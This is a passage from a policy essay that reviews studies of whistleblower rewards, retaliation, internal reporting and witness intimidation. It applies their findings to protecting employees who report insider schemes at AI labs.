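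*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) had a stronger design and found a smaller effect. It examined more than 5,000 of these suits, filed between 1994 and 2012. During that time, decisions by three appeals courts increased the payments whistleblowers could expect, but only in the districts under each court. Whistleblowers then filed 6.9% more suits in those districts. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, which suggests that the new information was worth pursuing.

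Dey and colleagues also tracked up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers. Only 21% of the employees reported no retaliation, and more than a third said they were fired. Yet their later incomes were only 7% to 9% lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of up to $6,500 a year. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of lost income. The income figures are rough because they are based on the median income of each person's neighbourhood.

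The SEC's reward programme is harder to evaluate because, as Berger and Lee (2022) point out, the Dodd-Frank Act applied to nearly all listed companies at once and left no obvious comparison group. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* uses companies that were already exposed to similar state laws. Some states paid people who reported accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested, so Dodd-Frank changed less for those companies than for the rest. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards cut their F-scores, which estimate how likely a company's accounts are to be misstated, by up to 22%.

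Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found significantly less fraud in financial reports after the programme began. Both results fit the idea that managers behave better when any subordinate might report them. But the programme combined rewards with protection from retaliation, so neither study isolates the effect of protection. An F-score might also fall because a company has learned to hide fraud better.

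POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* describes a third study, in which the researcher Wilde took 317 listed companies where employees had filed retaliation complaints between 2003 and 2010 and compared them with similar firms. According to Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, the companies with complaints had fewer accounting irregularities for at least two years afterward. A complaint can therefore do some good even if the employee loses the case.

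Rewards can also backfire. In experiments by Scheetz and Wall, knowing about the Dodd-Frank rewards seemed to make people more inclined to delay reporting. Some participants were unsure whether the award depended on the size of the fraud or the penalty. Someone who thinks it depends on the fraud has a reason to let the fraud grow, which would be a dangerous incentive for a witness to an insider scheme.

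### Reports inside the company

Most employees who see something wrong tell someone at work first, and larger rewards do not seem to change this. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the proportion of whistleblowers who had raised the matter internally before suing. According to the whistleblowers, companies usually ignored the problem. They tried to cover it up in 10% of cases and opened an investigation in only 6%. These figures cover only cases that ended in lawsuits, so they leave out the companies that listened and fixed the problem.

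Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, companies faced fewer lawsuits when more employees used the system, when reports contained more detail and when managers followed up more often. Good management could explain both the reports and the smaller number of lawsuits. Still, the result contradicts the common assumption that a company with many reports must have a lot of misconduct.

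Outsiders can also judge a lab's own reporting channel by comparing its rate of reports with that of other organisations. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report*, from a company that sells reporting systems, covers 2.37 million reports from organisations with about 77 million employees, or roughly three reports for every 100 employees. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would receive about 150. If it received only five, the most likely explanation would be that staff did not know about the channel or did not trust it.

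### Why silence can mean nothing

A company's staff may report nothing to a regulator even when something is wrong. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) explains why, using a model with three players: someone who may be doing wrong, a witness, and an authority that decides whether to intervene. The potential wrongdoer cannot see what the witness tells the authority, but can see whether the authority intervenes, and can threaten to punish the witness if that happens.

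Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an executive is running an insider scheme, and that one engineer would know about it. If she felt safe, she would report a scheme 80% of the time, so her silence would cut the chance of one to about 2%. But if the executive had frightened her so badly that she would report it only 5% of the time, her silence would lower the chance only to about 9.5%, and the regulator would learn almost nothing from it.

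The regulator can make things worse by promising to act on every report. If it investigates only when someone reports, an investigation proves that the engineer talked. The executive can threaten to end her career if there is any investigation. If she believes him, she stays silent, no investigator comes, and he never has to carry out the threat.

The remedy is to sometimes investigate without a report and sometimes not act on one. Suppose the executive initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the engineer has reported him. The table shows how likely he should think this is once an investigator arrives.

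| Regulator's policy | Chance of investigation after a report | Chance without a report | Chance that she reported, given an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on reports | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mixed, at a low level | 15% | 5% | 43% |
| Mixed, at a high level | 75% | 25% | 43% |

When an investigator comes under either mixed policy, the engineer probably did not report. Under the high-level policy, the executive would face an investigation a quarter of the time even if the engineer obeyed him. He would then have to fire someone who had done what he wanted, or show that his threat was a bluff. An anti-retaliation law penalizes each such firing, so the law and the unprompted investigations reinforce each other.

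The two mixed policies reveal the same amount about whether the engineer reported, because in both an investigation is three times as likely after a report. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) relies on this idea when it advises authorities to get witnesses to complain first, then step up enforcement without letting interventions reveal any more about who complained. However, a regulator using the high-level policy ignores a quarter of all true reports and investigates a quarter of the companies where nobody has complained.

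A regulator could not defend ignoring a report of a planned catastrophe, so for the most serious reports it would need another way to protect its source. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) argues that an authority should be able to justify any intervention on grounds independent of the report. Routine inspections would provide such grounds. If California examined the access logs for internal models at every large developer each quarter, an investigator who already knew where to look would arouse little suspicion. This would not take many inspectors, because there are only a handful of large developers.

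Current law mostly protects whistleblowers' names. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) observes that legal frameworks such as the European Union's typically require the reporting channel to be confidential, but that the follow-up to a report can still expose the person who made it. SB 53's anonymous channel has the same weakness.

Other employees also learn from what happens to a colleague who reports. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models this in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, each punishment that staff see makes them more confident that management will punish the next person too, and less willing to report. This effect doesn't depend on the employer's real motive. Even if OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers only for mishandling information, colleagues who believed otherwise would become more cautious.

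An authority also can't always make up for weak reports by combining several. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a court that combines accusations to decide whether someone has committed at least one offence, without saying which. If witnesses fear retaliation and the punishment upon conviction is severe, their reports can become almost useless as evidence. Investigating each specific allegation is safer than counting accusers.

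### What critics fear

Critics of whistleblower laws worry most about false reports. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a complaint to gain protection, and a large reward might tempt people to pursue a weak case. The studies of rewards found little sign of this. Dyck and colleagues found a smaller proportion of frivolous suits in health care, where whistleblowers can earn rewards, than in other industries. Dey and colleagues found that the proportion of suits that settled rose by about 3% when rewards increased, whereas a large increase in baseless claims should have reduced it.

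Honest mistakes could be a bigger problem at AI labs, because real insider schemes are presumably rare. Suppose that each year one in 1,000 employees at a lab of 5,000 people wrongly suspects a scheme and reports it, while a real scheme occurs once every ten years and has a 30% chance of being reported. The authorities would receive about 170 mistaken reports for every correct one. Investigators who understood the technology could manage five reports a year, but an office without such people would have good reason to stop paying attention to them.

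Leaked secrets are a more serious concern for AI labs than for most companies, and the studies of fraud and safety do not measure leaks. The studies do show that reporting can work without publicity. False Claims Act suits, which have exposed a great deal of health care fraud, stay under seal while the Justice Department investigates, so the accused company and its competitors do not see them. The risk of leaks is therefore a much stronger argument against protecting disclosures to the press than against protecting disclosures to the Attorney General.

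Protection might also make people less candid at work. A manager who knows that any colleague could become a whistleblower may write less down and invite fewer people to meetings. Laboratory experiments give this worry some support. In these experiments, protecting whistleblowers can deter a manager from embezzling, but it can also reduce cooperation between managers and employees if it makes reports more likely. At an AI lab, fewer notes and smaller meetings would also leave fewer witnesses. But Johnson and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that employees put more effort into innovation when their employer can't use the threat of dismissal to take the rewards.

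Investors seem to have expected the benefits of the SEC's whistleblower rules to outweigh the costs at companies that had lobbied against them. *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions*, by Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, found that these companies tended to have weaker whistleblower programmes of their own and more entrenched managers. As the rules moved towards adoption, their shares did better than those of similar companies that had not lobbied.

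### How far does this apply to AI labs?

The evidence on deterrence comes mainly from wrongdoing that leaves a standard record. Listed companies publish accounts, which outsiders can test for signs of fraud. AI labs publish no equivalent record of who used an unreleased model and for what. An employee who reports a hidden loyalty may have nothing to show an investigator, and executives have less reason to fear a report that no one can check. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) notes a similar problem with insider trading, which is often the work of one person and may leave no paper trail, so a potential whistleblower may struggle to gather evidence. Labs could make employees' reports easier to check by keeping access logs that the insiders cannot alter.

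Lab employees also have much more money at stake. Unemployment benefits changed the behaviour of ordinary workers, but they would mean little to an engineer who stood to lose $2 million in equity. The rewards that Dey and colleagues studied would also be small by comparison. If an engineer earned $557,000 a year, the median that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic, and lost 8.6% of that income, a $140,000 reward would cover less than three years of the loss. A law would have to protect equity to have a comparable effect on lab staff.

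Lab employees have less to fear than most workers in one respect, because their skills are in great demand. *Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* links the silence of workers who fear retaliation to how good their other job options are, and few workers have better options than AI researchers. But there are only a few frontier labs, and their leaders know one another, so an engineer could easily find another well-paid job and still never work on frontier models again. Dey and colleagues traced the careers of 89 False Claims Act whistleblowers and found that about half moved to a job at least as good as the old one, but 35% had to change industry.

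The difference in timing between company fraud and a secret insider scheme is the hardest to overcome. In three of the fraud cases Dyck and colleagues studied, the whistleblowers waited five to ten years for their rewards. Company frauds often continue for years and do more damage the longer they last, so even a slow case can stop one. But a break-in at a rival lab might be over in a weekend, and a successful attempt to seize power could put the insiders in charge of the authorities meant to judge them.

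The prospect of a report can still deter wrongdoing before a court acts. Injuries fell within a year of the courts changing their rule, long before most lawsuits under the new rule could have finished, because employers changed their behaviour in advance. Executives considering a scheme may likewise hold back if they think a colleague would report them, but they have much less reason to do so if they expect to succeed before anyone can act.
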